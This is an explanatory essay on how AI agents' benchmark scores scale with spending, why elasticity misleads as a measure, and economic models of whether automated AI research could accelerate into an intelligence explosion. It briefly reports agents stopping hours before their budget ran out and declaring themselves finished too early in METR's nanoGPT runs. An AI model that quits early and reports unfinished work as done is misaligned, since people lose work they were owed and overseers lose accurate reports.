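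### Discoveries that depend on one another

The model also assumes that picking one apple doesn't affect the others. This was roughly true of Karpathy's 20 changes, which could all be added to the same program. It was less true in the longer contests, where the value of a change could depend on what else was in the program. Prime Intellect reports that when Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began to test pairs that made the program worse separately but better together. Kimi K3 removed two features that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. Claude Opus 5 set a record by revisiting a setting it had already tuned, after other parts of the program had changed.

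Human discoveries can also make new improvements easy for agents to find. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could read what other contestants had published. Over about two weeks and 10,000 training runs, the Claude agent got down to 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. Its winning program combined Contra-Muon, a recent method by a human contributor, with other people's ideas, and the agent tuned the result. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents needed new human records to keep improving.

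GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May with access to other contestants' work, but only to 3,234 in August without it. Access to those human ideas probably explains only part of the difference, because the May experiment also used far more computing power and more human guidance.

If each human discovery lets agents make several smaller ones, both of the model's main results need qualifying. Agents have more to do after every human breakthrough, so it is no longer best to finish with them before relying on people. Human work is also worth more than the apples people pick themselves. An inventor who improves a program by 2 per cent might make possible another 5 per cent of gains by agents, but would be credited with only 2 per cent in a record of who submitted what.

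### Bumpy landscapes

Cunningham and Shetty see apple-picking as a simple case of finding the highest point in an unknown landscape. Each position is a possible design for a program, and its height is how well that design performs. Two hikers in fog might both be 1,000 metres above sea level, one on top of a small hill and the other partway up a mountain. The first must go down before going any higher, while the second can keep walking uphill.

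Researchers usually start from the best existing program and change parts of it, so the program they start from, and not just its score, affects what they can find next. If each new attempt were instead random and unrelated to the current program, the chance of beating the record would depend only on how high the record was. Samuel Kortum used this kind of random search in a 1997 economic model of research.

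The results someone can reach also depend on how they search. A searcher who makes small changes and keeps only the ones that help will stop at the top of the nearest hill, where no small change improves the result. Reaching a higher hill may require several changes that make the result worse at first. Cunningham and Shetty conjecture that AI agents are good at climbing nearby hills and worse at finding distant ones.

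The agents in Prime Intellect's May experiment fit this description. They kept adding components and seldom tried removing any, and Codex could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. They also sometimes rejected a new training method before adjusting basic settings to suit it, such as the size of each update to the model's parameters, so they didn't find out how well the method could work. Three months later, Claude Fable 5 searched for changes that helped only in pairs. This went a little beyond looking for improvements one change at a time, so agents may already be getting better at searching more widely.

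Tao, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air, higher than any person. They can reach the top of a low wall in one jump, but they have been poor at partial progress. Mathematicians normally climb more gradually and leave markers that show others where to continue. A count of solved problems would record a failed proof as zero whether it came from a person or an AI, even though the person may leave a useful lemma and the AI may leave nothing.

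## How elasticity with respect to effort misleads about an agent

Starting from an untouched tree, the robot has picked more apples than the human after one unit of spending, but fewer after ten. Similarly, which of two AI agents scores higher can depend on how much an evaluator lets them spend, because each score is only one point on a performance curve.

Two agents with very different abilities can have the same elasticity, and an agent's elasticity can fall when the agent gets better. This matters when the curve is still climbing at the spending limit, because the evaluator may then want to report how steeply it climbs, and elasticity is an obvious measure.

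### How much scores rise with spending

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cybersecurity evaluations usually allow. In later results from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved about 8 per cent of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million.

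Token limits cut off long tasks first. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent used to complete the task. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a lot. One of AISI's longest tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

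The time horizon therefore depends on the token limit. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models at 80 per cent success rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend among models from the past year became about 60 per cent steeper. The horizon would then double about every three months, rather than every five as it seemed to under the lower limit.

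McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. An agent could keep submitting answers, up to 999 of them, until it ran out of tokens or started repeating itself. In half of the runs the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. This table compares the usual token limits with the higher ones, averaging over both kinds of run:

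| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

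The token limit on TerminalBench rose by less than half, so the small gain there doesn't show that the curve is flat. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI measures from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25 per cent on the two software benchmarks. On HealthBench, by contrast, raising the limit more than 600-fold made almost no difference. AISI suggests extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems.

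### Curves for people and agents

RE-Bench provided early performance curves for people and agents on the same problems. Agents outscored human experts when given two hours per problem but fell behind them when given 32. According to METR, the curves cross in the same way on PaperBench, in which people and agents try to reproduce published research.

As joelbkr recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR's staff expected RE-Bench to be far too hard for the models of the time and thought the agents' progress would soon stop. Scores within a single attempt usually levelled off, but the best score across attempts kept rising as the number of attempts grew.

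Later comparisons often gave people and agents different budgets, which can account for part of the gap between their scores. In PaperBench, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Each machine-learning task in WeirdML would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while agents spend a few dollars at most. As joelbkr points out, agents might do much better if evaluators spent as much on them as on people.

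The two curves may also stop crossing as agents improve. They cross only because agents' returns diminish sooner than people's, and METR expects that to end at some point. The agent's curve could then be higher at every budget.

### One long run or many runs

An evaluator can draw a performance curve from a single long run by recording the agent's best score after it has spent $10, $100, $1,000 and so on. Or the evaluator can start a new run for each budget and tell the agent how much it may spend. METR notes that the two methods are comparable only if the agent's actions depend on what has happened so far, not on what it expects to happen later.

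People plan their work around the time they have. Someone with a week to write a report might spend the first day reading and have written nothing by that evening, while someone with one day would start writing at once. How much a person has written after the first day of the week is therefore a poor guide to what they could finish if they had only a day. METR doesn't know how large this effect is for agents.

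Agents can also stop before their budget runs out. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours to improve a language model by further training, but several agents stopped after two to four hours on average. Their curves are flat after that because they stopped working, and nobody knows how much more they could have achieved. In METR's nanoGPT experiments, agents often declared themselves finished too early, so METR prompted them to continue.

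A third method is to divide the budget between several independent attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent on FrontierMath, where the share fell for three of the newer models. Splitting gives an agent more chances to start in the right direction but less time to build on its work in each attempt.

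Counting a question as solved if any attempt is right also assumes that someone can identify the right attempt. This is easy on RE-Bench, because agents can see their scores as they work. For a medical question, it may be as hard as answering the question. The slope of a performance curve therefore depends on how the evaluator drew the curve, and anyone comparing two agents' slopes should check that the same method was used for both.

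### Why evaluators use elasticity

Elasticity works best for an agent whose score never levels off and follows a power law, *s* = *kx*<sup>*a*</sup>. The elasticity is then *a* at every budget, so an evaluator can draw the whole curve from *a* and the score at any one budget.

The elasticity leaves out *k*, so one agent could score ten times as high as another at every budget and still have the same elasticity. A success rate also can't follow a rising power law for ever, since it can't go above 100 per cent.

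Many agents' curves are closer to log-linear, which means that each doubling of spending adds a fixed number of points instead of raising the score by a fixed percentage. On such a curve, the elasticity falls as the score rises. Suppose two models both gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in budget. If the weaker model scores 20 per cent and the stronger one 40 per cent, their elasticities are about 0.22 and 0.11, so the stronger model appears half as responsive to extra spending even though both gain the same number of points from it.

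McFadyen and colleagues found something like this on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models scored higher, but the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in tokens had almost no relationship with release date. If the score rises while the gain in points stays the same, elasticity falls. On the cybersecurity tasks, by contrast, newer models had higher scores and steeper curves.

### Reach drops out

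All the quantities are known in the apple tree example. Cunningham and Shetty don't report elasticities for it, so the ones here are new calculations from their formula. As before, half of the 100 apples are low, and the agent picks low apples ten times as fast as the human for the same money.

An agent working alone has picked a share λ(1 − exp(−*r*<sub>A</sub>*x*)) of the apples after *x* units of spending. At that point it is picking at a rate of λ*r*<sub>A</sub> exp(−*r*<sub>A</sub>*x*). To get the elasticity, multiply the rate by *x* and divide by the share already picked:

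ε = *r*<sub>A</sub>*x* / (exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>*x*) − 1).

The agent's reach, λ, appears in both the rate and the share, so it cancels out of the elasticity. After one unit of spending, an agent that can reach 10 per cent of the tree has picked about 6 apples, and an agent that can reach 90 per cent has picked about 57. Both have an elasticity of 0.58, so a farmer who saw only the elasticities could not tell the two agents apart.

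The formula also describes a simple benchmark in which an agent can eventually solve a share λ of the tasks and can never solve the rest. Elasticity would then miss any improvement that came from being able to solve new tasks. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two separate runs, and found that newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks they examined. On tasks they could already solve, newer models used fewer tokens in only four of the six benchmarks.

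Real tasks vary more than apples on two levels of a tree. If the newly unlocked tasks also need larger budgets, the curve will keep rising for longer and the elasticity will reflect some of the change, but it can still miss a great deal. On The Last Ones, the curves of the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off, so both models had elasticities close to zero at the end. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

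### A faster picker with a lower elasticity

Comparing the agent with the human is even more misleading. This table gives their positions after each has spent one unit on an untouched tree:

| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Apples picked | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| Current rate of picking (apples per unit) | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Elasticity of apples picked | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Elasticity of apples left | −0.27 | −0.10 |

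The agent has picked more than three times as many apples as the human and is still picking twice as fast. Yet its elasticity for apples picked is much lower, because elasticity is the current rate divided by the average rate so far. The human's rate has hardly changed since the start, so this ratio is close to 1. The agent's rate has fallen from 50 apples per unit to 18.4.

Making the agent better can lower its elasticity further. If it worked twice as fast, it would pick 43 apples with the first unit of spending instead of 32, but its elasticity would be 0.31 instead of 0.58, because it would have picked more of the low apples by then and be further along the flat part of its curve.

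Cunningham suggests that agents have a lower elasticity than people at every level of spending. In the apple-tree example, this holds whatever the agent's reach, as long as the agent works faster than the human. An evaluator can test this claim without spending enormous sums, which is why Cunningham prefers it to the related claim that agents can never match people on some tasks. The elasticity claim is about how quickly returns diminish, not whether people are better than agents.

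### Apples picked or apples left

The comparison reverses in the last row of the table, which gives the number of apples still on the tree. There, 1 per cent more spending reduces the agent's number by 0.27 per cent and the human's by only 0.10 per cent. The agent now seems more responsive to spending, although neither of them has changed.

The same choice comes up with real scores. Suppose that 10 per cent more spending raises an agent's success rate from 90 to 91 per cent. The success rate has risen by 1.1 per cent, so its elasticity is about 0.11. But the failure rate has fallen by a tenth, from 10 to 9 per cent, so its elasticity is −1. A company that has to pay for every mistake would probably care more about the second figure. METR similarly argues that raising reliability from 95 to 100 per cent can be worth far more than raising it from 40 to 45.

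Calculating elasticity from the apples left also makes it depend on how much of the tree the agent can reach. After one unit of effort, it is −0.04 for the agent that can reach 10 per cent of the tree and −0.77 for the one that can reach 90 per cent. That would be a good reason to prefer this measure if evaluators always knew how many apples there were. They know the total for a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks. But nobody knows the shortest possible time in which a program could train a language model, so nobody can calculate what share of the possible improvement remains.

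### Position on the curve and earlier work

The agent's elasticity for apples picked is 0.95 after 0.1 units of spending, 0.58 after one unit and 0.16 after three. An evaluator who could afford only 0.1 units would measure 0.95, the same as the human's elasticity after one unit. If the evaluator then assumed a power law and extended it to three units, they would forecast about 121 apples, although the tree has only 100 and the agent would pick 48.

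Earlier work on the tree also makes elasticity misleading. Suppose another agent of the same kind has already spent one unit there. The new agent's first unit of spending gets it only 12 apples instead of 32, but its elasticity for newly picked apples is still 0.58, because its curve is lower but has the same shape. Its elasticity for apples left changes from −0.27 to −0.12. If a human had done the earlier unit of work, neither elasticity would have changed.

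One way of scoring misses the earlier agent's effect completely, and the other makes the new agent seem less capable. If the evaluator counts both agents' apples and spending together, the elasticity for apples picked is 0.31.

The nanoGPT contest has the same problem with human effort. METR estimates, very roughly, that contributors had put in about $250,000 of labour by April 2026, and that each further 1 per cent of speed cost about $2,500. On these figures, 1 per cent more spending buys 1 per cent more speed, an elasticity of 1. Counting only from the nineteenth record, which leaves out about $50,000 of earlier work, gives an elasticity of 0.8. For a newcomer who has spent $10,000 since joining, 1 per cent more spending is only $100 and the elasticity is 0.04, even though an hour of work is equally productive in all three cases.

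The cost also depends on when the work took place. Before the nineteenth record, each 1 per cent gain in speed cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly adopting ideas that others had already developed.

### When the slope is the right thing to report

Slopes are still useful for some decisions. A manager with another $1,000 to spend on an agent needs to know how much that money will improve its results, and what the agent achieved with the first $1,000 matters only as a guide to that. The local slope of the curve is the right measure here. A score at a fixed budget can be the wrong measure, because an agent with a high score will gain little from extra money if its curve is flat.

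Elasticity can give the right answer if the score and the spending come with it, because

slope = elasticity × score / spending.

For the agent after one unit, this is 0.58 × 31.6, or about 18 apples per unit. For the human it is 0.95 × 9.5, or about 9. The manager should therefore give the next small amount of money to the agent, even though the human has the higher elasticity.

METR avoids part of the problem by reporting dollars per 1 per cent of improvement. This compares a percentage with an amount of money, so it doesn't matter how much someone has already spent. On the apple tree, the human always removes apples at a rate of 10 per cent of those left per unit of effort. The agent's rate starts at 50 per cent, falls to 27 per cent after one unit, and reaches 10 per cent after 2.2 units, which is when the best plan for a shared budget switches from the agent to the human.

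Elasticity also has a useful meaning at the budget a well-run company would choose. Cunningham considers a company that keeps spending until the last dollar brings in one dollar of value. At that point the slope of value against spending is 1, so the elasticity equals spending divided by value. If the elasticity is 0.2, the company gets an average of $5 of value for every $1 it spends.

Suppose a unit of effort costs $1,000 and each apple sells for $100. For the original agent working alone, the best budget is about $1,610, which gets 40 apples worth $4,000, and the elasticity there is 0.40. For an agent that can reach 90 per cent of the tree, the best budget is about $2,200, which gets 80 apples worth $8,000. This agent is more valuable, but its elasticity is lower, at 0.27. Reach no longer cancels out, because it affects how much the company should spend.

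Cunningham concludes that a company's spending on agents can be a poor guide to their value. If agents' returns diminish faster than people's, agents will usually account for a larger share of the value than of the spending. But the calculation adds the contributions of people and agents as separate amounts, so it doesn't cover cases where they compete for the same easy gains or develop an idea together.

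A manager also needs to know what range of budgets the slope comes from and what state the work was in at the start. METR's nanoGPT runs used budgets of up to $10,000 and started from a program that already included some improvements by AI. A slope from those runs is a reasonable guide to what another $1,000 would achieve on the same program, but a much weaker guide to what $1 million would achieve, or to progress on a program that no agent has worked on. AISI is developing ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs, but lists whether this can work as an open question.

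## Elasticity in models of AI research

Economists use elasticities to describe whole fields of research as well as single agents. In models of AI research, the output is a better stock of algorithms, and the input is the effort people and AI systems put into improving it. Whether AI could keep accelerating its own development seems to depend on whether one elasticity is above or below 1.

### The standard model

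Most of these models start from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. With *L* for research effort and *A* for the stock of technology, its formula is

*dA*/*dt* = *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>.

Here λ describes the returns to parallel effort (in the apple-picking model, the same letter stood for the agent's reach). If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the speed of progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The other exponent, β, describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The percentage growth rate is *L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>, so if β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research effort.

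Automation could change this, because AI researchers are themselves software. Suppose that AI can do every research task, that the amount of computing power is fixed, and that *A* measures how efficiently AI systems run. Doubling *A* then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Putting this into the formula gives

*dA*/*dt* ∝ *A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>,

and a growth rate proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists call the ratio *r* = λ/β the returns to research effort, and this is why they treat *r* = 1 as a threshold.

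*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same computers can run two such researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next takes 6 papers and 3 months, the one after that takes 18 papers and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take 8 months in total. The threshold is a factor of 2 because the number of researchers also doubles each time.

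The returns to research effort, *r*, can also be read as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is about 0.63 in the first example and 1.7 in the second. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* from past data, from when people did the research. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

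*r* shows whether progress would speed up, but not how quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make *r* about 1.4. If software initially takes 4.5 months to double, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Halving both exponents leaves *r* unchanged, but the same calculation gives about 32 months. The longer estimate may be more realistic, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which versions of the model usually rule out.

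### Estimates of *r* and their data

Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | not given |

The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish's developers have recorded how much each change improved the program's play and how many tests they ran, according to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Epoch AI converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount, and it gives this estimate more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software.

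For those, researchers usually have only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compare with growth in the number of people publishing in the field. Each estimate rests on a single data point, so nobody can check whether the formula fits. Eth and Davidson got the even rougher figure of 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

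Counting authors also misses ideas that come from neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which came from image recognition research. If the neighbouring fields have grown at a different rate, the estimate of *r* will be too high or too low.

The output data also don't match the feedback loop, which depends on how many AI researchers a company can run. The estimates for language models and computer vision measure how efficiently developers can train a model. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the returns are similar for training efficiency and running efficiency.

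Computing power grew quickly over the period these estimates cover, and it may explain some of the improvement in algorithms, because researchers need it for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour contributes to research in the same proportion, and AI multiplies the labour while compute stays fixed, the return for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Eth and Davidson make a smaller adjustment. They first guessed that *r* was between 1 and 4, partly because the data leave out improvements made after the main training run, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 assuming fixed hardware. They didn't lower it further because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

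Algorithmic efficiency is also not a single number, because the benefit of an algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute, leaving a gain of only about 2.6-fold that applies at every size of training run.

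Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more compute. They also suggest a less restrictive explanation for the historical pattern, which is that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because compute was growing. If so, they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

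### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

The elasticity in these models depends on how someone measures technology. Suppose that *dA*/*dt* is proportional to *A*<sup>*q*</sup>, with *q* = 1.4. If someone records the square of *A* instead, the exponent becomes 1.2, and if they record the square root, it becomes 1.8. In general, using *B* = *A*<sup>*c*</sup> changes the exponent from *q* to

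1 + (*q* − 1)/*c*.

For any positive *c*, this is on the same side of 1 as *q*. Two economists who measured technology differently in this way would report different elasticities but agree on whether growth was speeding up.

Comparing *r* with a threshold of 1 requires care, because both depend on how *A* is measured. Squaring *A* doubles *r*, but it also raises the threshold to 2, because the effective number of AI researchers is then proportional to the square root of the new measure. The threshold is 1 only if *A* rises in proportion to the effective number of researchers. Chan and colleagues make this assumption for training efficiency and call it potentially questionable. If doubling training efficiency increased the effective number of researchers by only 41 per cent, *r* would need to be above 2, and the central estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall short. If doubling efficiency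 quadrupled the effective number of researchers, *r* would only need to be above 0.5.

Taking logarithms is a more drastic change, because it turns exponential growth into linear growth, as it does with the time horizon. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raised this as a difficulty for predictions of ever faster growth in intelligence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen linearly, so people often describe the programs as improving only linearly. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

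Changing the measure can also hide growth that is faster than exponential. If the logarithm of *A* doubles every year, *A* eventually outgrows every exponential. A plot of the logarithm would show ordinary exponential growth, and taking the logarithm again would give a straight line.

If *A* goes to infinity in a finite time, so do its logarithm and any positive power of it. Suppose that *dA*/*dt* = *A*<sup>2</sup>, with time in years, and that *A* starts at 1. It reaches 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 and 1,000 after 0.999, and goes to infinity after one year. Its logarithm to base 10 is only 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it also goes to infinity after one year.

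This agreement holds only if neither measure has a ceiling. Ord gives the example of a system whose average time between mistakes goes to infinity, which means only that its accuracy reaches 100 per cent. An infinite METR time horizon would similarly mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

Ord also doubts that real research could produce divergence, because it proceeds in steps. Developers have to design, train and deploy one system before it can help to build the next. Technology could become infinite by a fixed date only if they completed infinitely many rounds, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. For example, rounds of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on would add up to 2 years. If every round took at least a week, technology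 could never become infinite in finite time, no matter how large the improvement in each round.

A doubling time combines the length of a round of research with the size of the improvement it produces, so it can't distinguish shorter rounds from larger improvements. A loop that doubles technology every month has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two months. If the improvements keep getting larger, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the rounds stay the same length. Progress could then still be extremely fast, but whether it counted as linear, exponential or faster than exponential would depend on the scale used to measure technology.

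### Multiplying elasticities around a loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by multiplying the elasticities around their whole feedback loop, from algorithms to capability to research effort and back to algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating without more outside inputs if the product is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

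The return to research is the same ratio as *r*, with research effort now including experiments as well as labour. Better algorithms raise capability, *C*, which in turn adds research effort, so the units of *C* cancel. Replacing *C* with its square doubles the percentage increase in the measure from a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, but halves the research effort added by each 1 per cent increase in the measure.

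This makes it possible to use the ECI, even though it is an interval scale and elasticities need a ratio scale. Cunningham and colleagues define *C* as *e*<sup>ECI</sup>, so adding a point to the ECI always multiplies *C* by the same factor. Moving the zero of the ECI multiplies every value of *C* by a constant, which doesn't affect elasticities. Changing the size of a point raises *C* to a power, and the effect cancels around the loop.

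They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores to estimate that the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The remaining elasticity therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or 0.15, which gives their condition of a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each ECI point.

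To see how close this threshold is, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model found no clear effect of AI on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold, and the researchers think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

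A calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' figures also puts the loop below the threshold. In one version of the model, the missing elasticity equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 for the degree to which better models can substitute for more copies. For the elasticity to reach 0.15, that share would have to be between half and all of the research budget, depending on that number. Companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

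The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, measured across every stage of training, improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assumed, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

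The cancellation also works only if both elasticities come from the same part of the scale. The calculation combines a slope from many years of models with a productivity gain from recent ones, so if newer benchmarks have stretched the top of the ECI, the loop will look weaker than it is. If they have stretched it by half, doubling efficiency now adds about 6.8 points instead of 4.5, and each point needs to raise research productivity by only about 10 per cent, close to the estimated 9.

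The return per point may also be rising. Anthropic's staff doubled their estimate of their own productivity gain in the months before METR's October assessment. This meets the condition if the models gained less than about 4.5 points over that time, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. The loop would then be close to the threshold, assuming that staff can judge their own productivity and that research speeds up as much as they do. The second assumption is doubtful, because research also depends on experiments that faster engineers can't speed up.

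### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split *C* into narrow capability, which contributes to finding better algorithms, and broad capability, which contributes to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

AI's ability to optimise algorithms and its broad capability could rise together for years and then diverge. Computers can check automatically whether a program is faster, so AI could become very good at optimising algorithms with little human input. Progress on work that is harder to check might depend on data that people produce slowly. If so, each further improvement in algorithms would add less to broad capability, and economic growth might not accelerate even though algorithmic progress did. Cunningham and colleagues think an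 acceleration in narrow capability is more likely in the near future. They expect it would affect AI research and also much of mathematics and software, where computers can check the results too.

A similar problem can arise within the loop and stop it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours of computing time, and AI can speed up only one of them. When that process becomes twice as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 75. The next doubling brings it to 62.5, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. Growth is rapid at first but ends when the other process accounts for nearly all the remaining time. An elasticity measured at the start would be far too high for later forecasts, and forecasters couldn't foresee the slowdown from a single figure for total efficiency.

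### Many weak researchers and one strong one

In the standard model with full automation, better algorithms increase the number of automated researchers without making any of them better at research. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion and doesn't regard it as a model of growing intelligence. Eth and Davidson do include gains in capability. They count a gain as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's total output as doubling efficiency would. This puts quality and quantity on the same scale, but it assumes that enough weaker researchers can always replace a stronger one.

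In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects to the assumption that research effort is a single quantity. If it were, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and thinks it equally implausible that enough copies of a weak model could always replace a strong one.

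Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and gives AI two separate ways to improve. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output AI produces on those tasks per unit of compute. People must do the remaining tasks, and extra output on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another.

Tadepalli's formula can be applied to a laboratory with 100 human researchers. In this table, AI labour is measured in the equivalent number of researchers, and total research capacity in the number of people who could do the same research without AI:

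| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour | Total research capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | about 430 |
| 50% | 10,000 | about 550 |
| 50% | unlimited | about 590 |
| 91% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 91% | 10,000 | about 7,250 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises capacity to no more than about 590, because the 100 people still have to do the other half. This ceiling is

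*L* / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>,

where *L* is the number of people, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ describes how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61.

Making AI more capable raises the ceiling but doesn't add AI labour. With AI labour equal to 1,000 researchers, capacity can't exceed 1,100, the total labour available. Once AI can do 91 per cent of the tasks, learning the rest only spreads the same labour over more tasks. The last row of the table is much higher because both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour have increased.

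AI research can raise the ceiling or increase the amount of AI labour, and the slower of these two improvements determines the pace of progress in the long run. The return on each is the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1, however high one of them is.

### Returns of 3.45 and 1.07

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI is learning to do them. The distribution of task lengths shows how much more of the work AI can do each time the horizon doubles. In the main estimate, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to training compute, which a software feedback loop couldn't increase.

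For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving the most attention to how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score has fallen. The results are:

| | Capability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of return | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| 95 per cent interval | 0.60 to 8.22 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Share of simulations with a return above 1 | 85% | 56% |

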